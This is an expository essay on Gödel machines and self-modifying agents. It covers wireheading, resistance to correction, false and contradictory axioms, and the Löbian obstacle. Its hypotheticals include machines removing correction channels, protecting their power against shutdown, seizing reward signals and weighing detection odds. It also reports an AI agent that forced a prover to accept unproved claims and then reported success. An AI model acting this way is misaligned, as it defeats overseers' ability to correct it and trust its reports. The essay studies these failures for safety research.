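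A bargain may also produce the wrong utility function. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a machine that cares only about making paperclips realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, because that will produce the most paperclips. The warehouse machine would have a similar reason to look for the smallest concession the company would accept, which might be to pack orders in the morning and press the button in the afternoon.

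### Changes that make no difference to the old function

Under the relaxed target theorem, the machine can also accept rewrites that leave its expected score the same, whether they make it noisier or quieter. Suppose the robot can take either of two equally fast routes through the warehouse, one of which passes an office where people are working. The designers forgot to include noise in the utility function, so they propose a rewrite that makes the machine choose the route away from the office. The relaxed theorem permits this repair if making the switch uses up no useful time.

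The relaxed version also permits changes that the designers would regret. Suppose they extend Schmidhuber's design with a routine in p that lets them load new code without a target theorem. They can then correct the machine from outside, but the routine is part of the software that the machine can rewrite. Whether the routine survives depends on what the machine can prove about how the designers will use it.

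| What the designers will do with the channel | Score if the machine keeps it | Score if the machine removes it | Strict version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the corrected axiom | 300 | 2,700 | Permits removal | Permits removal |
| Never use it | 2,700 | 2,700 | Forbids removal | Permits removal |
| Make the arm twice as fast | 5,400 | 2,700 | Forbids removal | Forbids removal |

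Both versions permit removal in the case the designers built the channel for. The strict version protects an unused channel, but only if the channel takes no useful time. If checking for messages slows the arm enough to lose a single reading, removing the channel raises the score, so the strict version permits removal. The designers' best protection may be that their behaviour is hard to predict. If the machine can't prove anything about what they will do with the channel, it has no target theorem and must leave the channel alone. This protection is weak, because the machine may later learn more about them from its inputs.

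### Successors that no longer search for proofs

The rule about changing the utility function is part of the machine's software, so a successor may not have it. Schmidhuber expects most successors to keep searching for proofs, but a machine that only has to press a button may delete its proof searcher. The warehouse machine might replace itself with a short loop that moves the arm up and down.

The loop couldn't correct itself, but people could easily correct it, because a program that only moves an arm does nothing to stop them from unplugging it. However, the machine can install the loop only after proving that doing so is worth more than carrying on without it. If its axioms implied that somebody would soon unplug the machine, it couldn't prove that, and a rewrite that protected the power supply first might be worth more.

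Other successors might keep rewriting themselves without proofs. The target theorem reflects their later changes only through the effect on expected utility, so it can be true even when a successor is risky. For example, a successor might press the button twice as fast but have a 1% chance of immediately ruining its own utility function and earning nothing. Its expected score is 0.99 × 5,400 = 5,346 points, almost twice the 2,700 points for carrying on, so the target theorem is true.

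So the gate protects the expected score under the old utility function, and it protects the function itself only to the extent that losing it would lower that score. This is little help to designers who want to correct the function, because there's no reason to expect an accidental change to produce the goal they intended.

### When people supply the reward

Although the formula in the warehouse example is fixed, the operator decides when to press the button. Suppose the operator starts by rewarding fast packing, then hears about broken cups and rewards only careful packing. The formula still gives 3 points for each reading of "11", but the machine now has to pack carefully to get them. The operator has changed what the machine should do without changing its code or needing a proof.

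A utility function can also have fixed content, such as a formula that counts the parcels packed per hour. To move from speed to care, the designers would have to rewrite the formula, and the machine would reject a rewrite that lowered the count. Reward from people makes this kind of mistake much easier to fix, because an operator who has been rewarding the wrong kind of packing can stop. But if the formula rewards the signal instead of the operator's satisfaction, the operator can't fix that from the console because the mistake is in the formula.

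This arrangement works only while people control the signal, and the formula gives the machine a reason to take control of it. Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe this as a general problem with agents that learn from rewards, which have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. It is usually called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

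Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in an argument that Hibbard summarizes, show how strong the incentive is. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others, including observations of maximum reward. Let the maximum be 1 per step, r the average reward for honest work, and P the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, while doing without it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the box is the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If honest work earns half the maximum, this threshold is two-thirds, and an agent can become much surer than that by exploring its surroundings.

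Supervision would deter the machine only if people were very likely to catch it. Suppose people would notice the arm immediately with probability q, and would then shut the machine down before it earned anything. Pressing the button has an expected value of (1 − q) × 2,700 points, which is less than the 300 points for honest work only if q is above 8/9, or about 89%. Even then, the machine could gain by finding a way to make detection less likely.

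In Miller and colleagues' view, a machine that wireheads still has its original goal, and its designers were wrong about what that goal was. They thought the goal was to satisfy the operator, but it was to maximize a number, and satisfying the operator was only the best method the machine had found so far. This fits the Gödel machine well, which presses the button because its utility function hasn't changed.

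One remedy is to define utility in terms of the world instead of the signal. Omohundro uses the example of a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, the robot can increase it without playing, but it would gain nothing by doing so if its utility depended on the games themselves. For an agent that has to learn about its environment, Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of the environment from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of the model.

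Such an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent observes a switch and earns 1 point whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It predicts reliably on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it uses a delusion box, it can no longer see the switch, and its average drops to 0.5. Everitt and Hutter's own proposal also separates the reward from the goal. Their agent treats rewards as evidence about a utility function it has to learn, under a constraint that removes the incentive to wirehead.

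These proposals would give the warehouse machine less reason to press its own button. But the designers would still have to specify what a satisfied operator is, and a mistake in that specification would be as hard to correct as the original one. It might also be easier for the machine to change the operator than to pack the orders well. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this problem "corrupting the reward generator" and suggests that the utility function should evaluate outcomes at one time by the values that people hold at another. If the machine used the operator's values from before it started work, it would gain nothing by manipulating the operator. But people could then no longer revise its goal, so the operator's change from rewarding speed to rewarding care would have no effect.

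### The case for a stable function

If the written utility function captures the intended goal, it is good that the machine refuses to change it. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a random mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. A Gödel machine with a sound axiom system would reject the arsonist's suggestion, because burning books scores badly under its current utility function.

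Stability becomes more important as a machine makes more rewrites. If each of 1,000 rewrites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally damaging the utility function, the function would have about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Ordinary testing could easily miss a fault that rare. If the axioms are true, a proof covering the successor's whole future would account for it, but the machine might still accept the risk for a large enough gain.

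The rule would also protect the machine from people who get access to it later, such as a thief or a new owner with worse intentions. It would obstruct a designer with an urgent correction in the same way, because the old function gives no special weight to what the designer wants. If the designers keep a separate means of control outside the machine's reach, they can correct the machine, but anyone who steals that means of control can change it too.

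Designers who make a utility function permanent are betting that they are less likely to have written it wrongly than someone is to corrupt it later. This may be a reasonable bet when they can state the goal exactly, as with finding a short route between cities. It looks much worse for a goal like satisfying an operator. Even mathematicians, who usually know precisely what they mean, can misstate a theorem when they translate it into a formal language.

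One possible fix is to write a utility function that allows for its own correction. *Corrigibility Transformation (2025)* attempts this, but it also has to avoid the opposite fault, a goal that gives the agent an incentive to change itself. For instance, if the warehouse machine earned points for every correction it accepted, it could raise its score by making mistakes on purpose.

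## A Gödel machine with the wrong axioms

Even with the right utility function, a Gödel machine can go wrong if its axioms misdescribe its hardware or its surroundings. Axioms too weak to prove that a good rewrite is good leave the machine unchanged. False axioms can make it carry out a harmful rewrite, and contradictory axioms allow any rewrite.

### Axioms that are too weak

Suppose the warehouse company has managed to repair its robot's utility function, so that points now measure what the company wants. The robot could drive faster between the shelves. On a dry day this would earn 50 extra points, but on a wet day the robot would skid and break things, at a cost of 20 points. If p is the probability that the floor is dry on a given day, the expected gain in points per day is

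50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20

This is positive if p is more than 2/7, or about 29%. The real floor is dry on 90% of days, so driving faster would gain 43 points a day. But if the axioms allow any value of p from 0 to 1, the machine can't prove the target theorem, and the robot keeps driving slowly.

The machine can record that the floor was dry on 90 of the last 100 days, but it can't use this to prove anything about tomorrow without an axiom that connects past days with future ones. Hibbard argues more generally that a proof-based agent has to assume some prior probabilities to infer anything about future observations, so he considers its logical certainty about the world an illusion.

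Schmidhuber accepts that the axioms must be strong enough to prove target theorems, but he sees no fundamental problem because the designers can insert all the traditional axioms of probability theory. Those axioms only give rules for calculating with p, so the designers still have to find out what p is. Strong mathematical axioms may not be enough either. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found that agents based on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, could not justify some obviously correct changes to themselves.

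Weak axioms do the least damage, since the machine keeps running the problem solver its designers gave it, but it also keeps that solver's faults. If the robot drove too fast from the start and the floor was usually wet, the machine couldn't prove that slowing down would be better.

### Axioms that are false but consistent

The designers could strengthen the axioms by adding that p is at least 1/2. The machine can then prove that driving faster gains at least 15 points a day, so it switches. But if the roof has started to leak and the floor is now dry on only 10% of days, driving faster loses the robot 13 points a day. The proof gate has still worked as Schmidhuber designed it, because every step of the proof is valid and the axioms are consistent.

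When the designers notice the breakages, they offer a replacement program that sets p to 0.1 and drives slowly again. The machine uses its current axioms to compare this program with keeping its current one. According to those axioms, driving slowly would lose at least 15 points a day, so the machine can't prove the target theorem. The false axiom prevents its own correction, much as a wrong utility function does.

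The machine also can't prove that the axiom is false, as long as its system is consistent. Every axiom is a theorem with a one-line proof, so proving its negation would produce a contradiction. New observations may make the system inconsistent, but they can't enable a consistent system to refute its own axioms.

Replacing the axioms with theorems that follow from them, as Schmidhuber allows, doesn't help either. It adds no errors, because anything that follows from the theorems also follows from the old axioms, but it can preserve an old one. For example, the machine might store as an axiom the theorem that driving faster gains at least 15 points a day. If it then deleted the mistaken axiom about the floor to free some memory, this consequence would remain, and the designers might find it harder to trace the problem back to the leaking roof.

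### Axioms that contradict each other

A contradiction can arise even if the designers' axioms are consistent with each other, because the machine can add observations to its proofs. Suppose the manufacturer has permanently wired a spare memory bit, bit 70, to 0, so a hardware axiom states that bit 70 is 0 at every step. Then a wire comes loose and the bit changes to 1. When a proof technique reads the bit with state2theorem, the instruction that turns the current contents of memory into a theorem, the resulting theorem contradicts the axiom.

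Let T be the target theorem for some replacement program. The technique can now write the following proof.

| Line | Theorem | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bit 70 is 0 at every step | Hardware axiom |
| 2 | Bit 70 was 1 at step 5,000 | Observation, through state2theorem |
| 3 | Bit 70 was not 1 at step 5,000 | Line 1 |
| 4 | Bit 70 was 1 at step 5,000, or T | Line 2 |
| 5 | T | Lines 3 and 4 |

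Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so any statement follows from them, including T. The machine finds a target theorem at the end of the proof and hands control to the replacement program.

Schmidhuber writes that the instructions for building proofs make it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem, but this holds only if the axioms are true. The instruction state2theorem has a safeguard against bits that change while the machine reads them, which doesn't help here because bit 70 stays at 1 during the reading.

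The proof doesn't depend on what the replacement program does, so the same five lines would work for any program. Since the search favours short proof techniques, it would probably first find a program that takes very few instructions to write, perhaps a handful of meaningless bits. The machine would then most likely crash. The same proof would also let the machine adopt a correction from the designers, but only if the search reached that correction first.

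### Contradictions that stay hidden

*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) explains that no procedure can detect every contradictory set of axioms. The software tools it discusses don't check for contradictions at all. One reason is that nobody can write a program that meets a contradictory specification, so the programmers should run into the problem sooner or later. The designers of a Gödel machine can't rely on this warning, because the machine can run normally even if its axioms describe it in a contradictory way.

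A contradiction can go unnoticed for a long time even when many people depend on the axioms. *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (extended version)* (Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller, 2021) describes a case from Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. In June 2008, one of Dafny's axioms for sequences stated that a sequence never has a negative length. Another stated that an operation called Build produces a sequence of whatever length the program requests, without excluding negative lengths. A request for length −1 therefore gives a sequence whose length is both −1 and at least 0, and a prover can use that contradiction to approve any program.

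More than a year passed before anyone found the contradiction. Dafny's prover uses an axiom only when certain expressions appear, and without the right expression it never used the two axioms together. A more thorough search would have exposed the contradiction sooner.

A better proof searcher could therefore be dangerous for a Gödel machine. If the machine switched to a faster searcher, it might find a contradiction in its axioms that the old one would never have reached. Bugariu and colleagues give a second example from Boogie, a tool that Dafny relies on. Boogie's axioms for maps, which are tables that link keys to values, contradict each other by design. This is harmless in practice because Boogie's type rules keep the prover from combining the axioms in the wrong way. But a prover with a different search method could combine them and accept incorrect programs.

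Designers can catch some of these cases with a simple check. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports on software that translates mathematics into formal language. Its translation of a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals seemed faithful until a review of the proof showed that the translation's assumptions contradicted each other. The software now replaces the statement to be proved with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it probably relies on a contradiction.

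The check would catch the proof about bit 70, because its five lines would prove a placeholder as easily as T. It would miss a proof that used the contradiction only in an earlier step. For example, a technique could use bit 70 to "prove" that a motor is twice as fast as it really is, and then derive T from the motor's speed by ordinary reasoning. That second half would fail with a placeholder in place of T, so the check would not flag the proof.

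Hibbard suggests avoiding hidden contradictions by reasoning only about finite sets. He argues that the universe can hold only a finite amount of information, so an agent doesn't need axioms about infinitely many numbers. If the designers define every function by its value in each of a finite number of cases, every statement is either true or false, and the system is consistent. In practice there would be far too many cases to list, so the designers would have to write equations instead and check that they are correct. The approach also wouldn't help with bit 70, where the problem arises only when the machine adds an observation that doesn't fit its definitions.

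### Schmidhuber's probabilistic reply

Schmidhuber's answer is to use probabilities. He writes that all physical hardware makes errors, so the most realistic Gödel machine may be one that treats no theorem as certain. Its axiom about bit 70 might state that the bit is 0 with a probability of 99.9999%. Reading a 1 would then be surprising but wouldn't contradict the axiom.

This avoids some contradictions, but the probabilities can be wrong. Suppose the robot has a sensor that reports whether a shelf is empty. The axioms allow only two possibilities, that the sensor is right 99% of the time or 90% of the time, and make them equally likely at first. In fact, an engineer has connected the sensor backwards, so it is always wrong. The robot checks ten readings by feeling along the shelf with its arm and finds that all ten are wrong.

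The probability of ten wrong readings in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, for a 99% sensor and 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a 90% sensor. The readings therefore favour the 90% sensor by 10 billion to one. The machine becomes almost certain that the sensor is right 90% of the time and keeps relying on it.

The table shows the probability the machine assigns to the next reading being right. In the last column, the axioms also assign an initial probability of one in a million to the sensor always being wrong.

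| Wrong readings so far | Only the 99% and 90% sensors | "Always wrong" also possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 6 | 90.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 0.0045% |

Six wrong readings are enough to make a one-in-a-million possibility the most likely one. But if the axioms leave the possibility out, its probability is zero and stays zero whatever the evidence, because the machine updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the evidence. The robot would be wrong about every shelf even though its axioms were consistent. The machine could even prove that it should rely on the sensor more, for instance by no longer checking shelves with the arm.

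Theorems about AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent with unlimited computing power, avoid this problem by assuming, as Schmidhuber notes, that the set of environments the agent considers includes the true one. The designers of a Gödel machine could make this more likely by allowing a very large set, such as every environment a computer could simulate, including those with backwards sensors. But the machine might then be unable to prove much, like the robot whose axioms allowed the floor to be wet every day.

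The designers could instead program the machine to stop and call them when its observations are extremely unlikely under every possibility it allows. Ten wrong readings would set off this alarm, since even the 90% sensor would produce them only once in 10 billion tries. But the alarm would be part of the software, so the machine could remove it after proving that stopping would lose it points.

### What people can do without a proof

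Schmidhuber defends the Gödel machine by saying that people also face improvements that have no proof, environments that no computer could simulate, and proofs that are too hard to find. But people can adopt stronger axioms (see the first section), and they can also act without a proof. After ten wrong readings, an engineer would suspect that someone had crossed the wires, swap them and try again. The engineer couldn't prove beforehand that this would work, and wouldn't need to, because the next few readings would show whether it had.

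People also handle contradictions differently. When they found the contradiction in Dafny, they looked for the faulty axiom instead of concluding that every program was correct. Bugariu and colleagues explain how to repair the axiom by adding a condition that rules out negative lengths. Dafny's own axioms couldn't have shown that this was the right repair, because they could also have been used to prove that it was harmful.

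Schmidhuber's claim is easier to defend if it is about certainty, since neither people nor machines can be certain of an improvement without a proof. But a machine could learn from trial and error, as an engineer does, if its designers let it accept rewrites on that basis. A Gödel machine can't do this because its designers chose to require a proof.

### Where errors remain in verified software

Formally verified software provides some evidence about how often designers would get the axioms wrong, because its developers also write down what a program should do and what they assume about its surroundings. They then use a computer to check a proof that, under those assumptions, the program does what they specified.

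In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each program lets several computers act as a single service.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar assumed that the network never loses or duplicates messages |
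| Specification | 2 | A test in Chapar checked a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover crashed |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code are the closest match to false hardware and environment axioms. Verdi's developers, for instance, assumed that the computer would always finish writing an entry to disk, even if it crashed halfway through. After such a crash, the program failed every time it tried to restart. The bug in IronFleet's build tool had much the same effect as contradictory axioms, because whenever the prover crashed, the tool approved any program, including programs that asserted something false.

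One of the specification bugs is disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap and didn't consider it a bug.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but found none. A year of bug reports for four comparable unverified programs contained 12 such errors. The study covered only three research prototypes, but the errors it did find were clearly concentrated in the developers' assumptions rather than in what they had proved.

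AI systems now write both programs and proofs, and similar errors turn up in their work. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software. An automatic prover confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to check, but the software still had defects. In one program for secure connections, the agent had swapped two pieces of data in the formula for encryption keys. The program seemed to work until it exchanged its first encrypted message with an independent program, OpenSSH. For most of the software, the prover had confirmed only that the code would run without errors such as overflows, so the order of the data was never part of the proof.

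One of Philipp's agents also added assumptions of its own. When it couldn't prove some of the statements, it used a command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded many parts of the code from checking. A Gödel machine couldn't add assumptions this way, since it would need a proof before changing its axioms. But its designers could add a convenient axiom because the machine wasn't finding any proofs.

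Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, asked the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications for 500 real software problems, using three proof tools. Only 56% of the specifications passed an audit. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of what the program had to do. When the model received a correct specification, it solved 95% of the problems, up from 85%.

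False axioms were much rarer, between 0% and 5% depending on the proof tool. This is encouraging, but the auditors could check these axioms by running the existing functions they described. An axiom about how often a warehouse floor will be wet over the next ten years is harder to check. Contradictions also seem uncommon. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found them in only a small fraction of AI-written specifications.

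Specifications that are too weak can lead to absurd results. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), one task was to sort a list of numbers and remove the duplicates. The specification required a number to be in the result exactly when it was in the original list and occurred once in the result. An AI system satisfied this by always returning an empty list, which works because both halves of the condition are then false for every number. In an example from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a specification should have required pairs of numbers with no common factor, but it only ruled out pairs in which both were even, so it accepted 3 and 6.

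A specification can also copy the fault it should detect. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that AI systems wrote for incorrect programs. In two sets of tests, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 and 21 specifications whose errors came from the faulty code, and 12 and 13 that were merely too weak. The designers of a Gödel machine would run a similar risk if they wrote its hardware axioms by observing faulty hardware.

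Neither proofs nor human reviewers catch every mistake of this kind. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher with experience in Lean reviewed 300 problems, each with a formal specification and a program for testing answers against it. The review and the team's attempts at proofs uncovered 14 specification errors. The reviewer alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three. For each of the nine errors found only by the reviewer, the team had already proved that the test program agreed with the specification, but the proof didn't expose the error because both were wrong in the same way.

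Testing assumptions against the real world is another way to find mistakes. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that, among other things, duplicates messages and interrupts disk writes, and detects 13 of their 16 bugs. Ma and colleagues tested each axiom by running the real function on many inputs, and rejected the axiom if any result violated it. The designers of a Gödel machine could do the same before they start it, and would probably discover a backwards sensor within minutes. They would have more trouble catching an axiom that is true in every situation they think to test but false in one the machine reaches only after rewriting itself.

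## Tiling agents: can a proof-based agent approve its own successor?

A Gödel machine can get stuck even if its utility function is right and all its axioms are true. Most useful successors will also act on proofs, so the machine has to prove that acting on those proofs will turn out well. Löb's theorem (1955) rules out the most natural way of doing this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport say that a property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to change it, so that the property repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor.

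### An agent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents are simpler than a Gödel machine. Each has a goal G, which it either achieves or doesn't, and as Hibbard points out, it doesn't maximize utility. It takes an action only after proving in its axiom system S that the action achieves G. One possible action is to build another agent.

Suppose agent M1 is considering building M2, which has the same goal and axioms but searches for proofs faster. M1 could check each of M2's actions separately if it could predict them all, but to predict them it would have to do all of M2's searching itself, and then it wouldn't need M2. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require M1 to approve M2 without knowing what M2 will do, which they call the Vingean principle. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a paper by Fallenstein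 and Soares on this kind of reasoning, which is called *Vingean reflection* after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

M1 can still read M2's code and argue as follows:

1. M2 will take some action, b.
2. M2's code allows b only if S proves "if M2 takes b, then G is achieved".
3. Whatever S proves is true.
4. So M2 will achieve G.

M1 may be able to prove steps 1 and 2 from M2's code. Step 3 is the claim that S is sound, which M1 would have to prove in S itself.

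### Löb's theorem

Write □A for "S proves A". Löb's theorem applies to any axiom system S that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic:

If S proves "□A → A", then S proves A.

S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. So if S could prove step 3 for every statement, it could prove every statement, including "if M2 burns down the warehouse, all the orders get packed". *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which A is a contradiction. "If S proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" amounts to "S is consistent", which a consistent S cannot prove.

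The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L, "If S proves L, then A," which refers to itself much as a self-printing program does. The table follows the version in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024). If line 1 is a theorem of S, so is every other line.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | Assumption |
| 2 | L is equivalent to (□L → A) | This is what L states |
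| 3 | □L → □(□L → A) | Line 2 turns a proof of L into a proof of its content |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □A) | Line 3, with *modus ponens* inside S |
| 5 | □L → □□L | S can check a proof of L, and so prove that the proof exists |
| 6 | □L → □A | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → A | Lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | L | Lines 7 and 2 |
| 9 | □L | S has proved L in line 8, and can prove that it has |
| 10 | A | Lines 7 and 9 |

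The derivation never uses the meaning of A, so it works just as well for a false statement as for a true one.

Restricting a machine to short proofs doesn't by itself avoid the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem covers proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies that version to two copies of a program that can read each other's code. Each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. Both searches succeed when the length limit is high enough, even though neither program cooperates until it has a proof about the other. A proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate, so if the statement "they cooperate" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof exists.

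### Postponing a task for ever

Suppose designers added step 3 to S as an axiom, under which whatever the enlarged system proves, including with this axiom, is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged system would prove every statement. Fallenstein and Soares show how this mistake could look in practice with an example they call the *procrastination paradox*.

An agent has to press a button once, and the day doesn't matter. Each morning it presses the button unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. If it waits, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day.

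On Monday, the agent works out that on Tuesday its code will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. By the added axiom, any such proof is correct. The agent has thus proved that the button will get pressed either way and that waiting is as good as pressing, so it waits. On Tuesday it has the same code and the same choice, so it finds the same proof about Wednesday and waits again.

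A deadline would make the same reasoning harmless:

| Day | Deadline on Friday | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Waits, relying on Tuesday | Waits, relying on Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Waits, relying on Wednesday | Waits, relying on Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Waits, relying on Thursday | Waits, relying on Thursday |
| Thursday | Waits, relying on Friday | Waits, relying on Friday |
| Friday | Presses the button | Waits, relying on Saturday |
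| Saturday | Has nothing left to do | Waits, relying on Sunday |

If the agent must press the button by Friday, every earlier proof that it will do so depends on it pressing the button that day. When there is no deadline, each day's proof depends on the next day's, and the agent never presses the button.

An agent with ordinary set theory as its axioms would press the button on Monday, because it couldn't prove that its later proofs were true. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from acting on a bad argument, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that any way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox. Replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough to avoid it. They report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to get around the obstacle, runs into almost the same paradox.

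### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem prevents S from proving its own soundness, but a stronger system may be able to prove that S is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a chain of successors based on this fact. Let T0 be ordinary set theory, let T1 be T0 plus the axiom "whatever T0 proves is true", let T2 be T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses T6, and that successor can do the same for one that uses T5.

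Each successor has fewer axioms and can prove less. After seven rewrites, the agent has only T0 and can't approve another successor this way. Starting with T1,000,000 would only delay this. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as a rewrite into an identical agent, since the agent of the next moment also acts on proofs. If every such decision used up a level, a machine that made 1,000 of them a second would run out of levels in less than 17 minutes.

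Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of proving power. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable.

Fallenstein and Soares are more hopeful about an endless series of sound systems, each able to prove the next trustworthy about a limited class of statements. These are claims that something a computer can check holds at every step t, such as "the robot has not dropped a parcel by step t". "The button will eventually get pressed" is outside this class, because no finite period of waiting could refute it.

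Using this series requires changing the utility function so that later rewards count for less and the total has a fixed limit. Rewards in the distant future then make almost no difference, and the machine can break a comparison between two programs into separate calculations that each cover a finite number of steps. The drawback is that designers have to discount future rewards even if they value them as much as present ones.

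### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver begins with a smaller problem than building a successor. Suppose M has an assistant that uses the same axioms and reports that it has proved A, a statement that would allow M to act. M knows that A is provable but can't conclude from this that A is true. M has to go through the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows that every step will be valid.

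A special rule could fix this case by letting M act on "A is provable" whenever it may act on A. But M might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. The rule doesn't cover this statement, though M should be able to act on it too.

Weaver's solution uses a weaker notion than truth. A statement is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow inferring "A is assertible" from "A", but not the reverse. When he adds them to an ordinary axiom system, the enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system still can't conclude that its theorems are true.

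Weaver then lets an agent act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A. In the harder example, A is assertible if it is true or provable, so M can prove that A is assertible, and act.

This works for an assistant that only reports theorems. A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve, because M1 must approve all its future decisions in advance. Weaver suggests that designers could avoid the problem by letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its code, so that the successor thinks but doesn't act.

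For a successor that does act, he applies assertibility repeatedly, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the agent achieves G." M1 needs a proof that its action makes G assertible with κ₁ layers, while M2 needs only κ₂ layers, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. M1 can prove that anything M2 proves is assertible, which supplies the extra layer, so M1 can approve M2. M2 can approve M3 in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

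An ordinary whole number that keeps going down by one eventually reaches zero, so Weaver leaves the values of κ₁, κ₂ and the rest unspecified. The axioms about these values are still consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. But M1 never proves that G will be achieved. It proves only that G is assertible an unspecified number of times over, and Weaver's axioms don't allow it to infer G from that. Designers might reasonably want a stronger guarantee before they let a successor take over.

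### The obstacle in Schmidhuber's machine

Fallenstein and Soares apply their argument to a Gödel machine that tries to rewrite itself into another with the same axioms. The original machine can't prove that these axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that its successor will act on a false theorem.

Schmidhuber's example of a faster proof searcher runs into this difficulty. A faster searcher would find later rewrites sooner, but this helps only if those rewrites are improvements. The machine's evidence that they are is that its successor will have proved it, and using that evidence requires step 3 again.

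The machine also has trouble with the other side of the target theorem, the value of carrying on unchanged. If its axioms were inconsistent, it could prove that any rewrite was an improvement, and it might happen to install the best possible program. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is strictly better than carrying on. The problem remains even if the replacement is simple and never uses another proof.

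Some rewrites avoid both difficulties. Suppose the machine now earns 1 point per step, no program can earn more than 5, and a simple loop would earn 5 at every step. Each step spent on the current program would lose 4 points, whatever the machine might find later, so it can prove that switching is better without proving anything about its own future theorems. The machine might also be able to justify speeding up its problem solver if it can show that the same later rewrites would follow at the same steps, since their effects might then cancel out in the comparison. Rewrites of the proof searcher are harder to justify, and the easiest successor to approve may be one that has stopped searching for proofs.

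Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by saying that the machine's first proof covers its whole future. The proof does have to cover that, but Löb's theorem blocks the obvious way of proving it. The Global Optimality Theorem doesn't help, because it concerns only the switches a machine actually makes and would hold even for a machine that never made any. However, Fallenstein and Soares show only that a general argument fails, so a particular rewrite may still have its own proof, especially if the successor uses weaker axioms.

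### Frozen axioms and weaker ones

The obstacle can prevent a machine from improving its axioms. Suppose the designers realize that the axioms are too weak and offer a replacement program with a true axiom added. The new system would prove everything the old one did and more. The machine can't prove that all the new system's theorems are true, because it would then have to prove the same about the old system, which it can't do.

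A chain of weaker systems lets the machine change, but it removes the wrong axioms. Each system from T7 down to T1 contains everything in the one below it, so if the designers put a false statement about the warehouse floor into T0, every successor would inherit it. The only axioms that disappear are those that let the machine approve successors.

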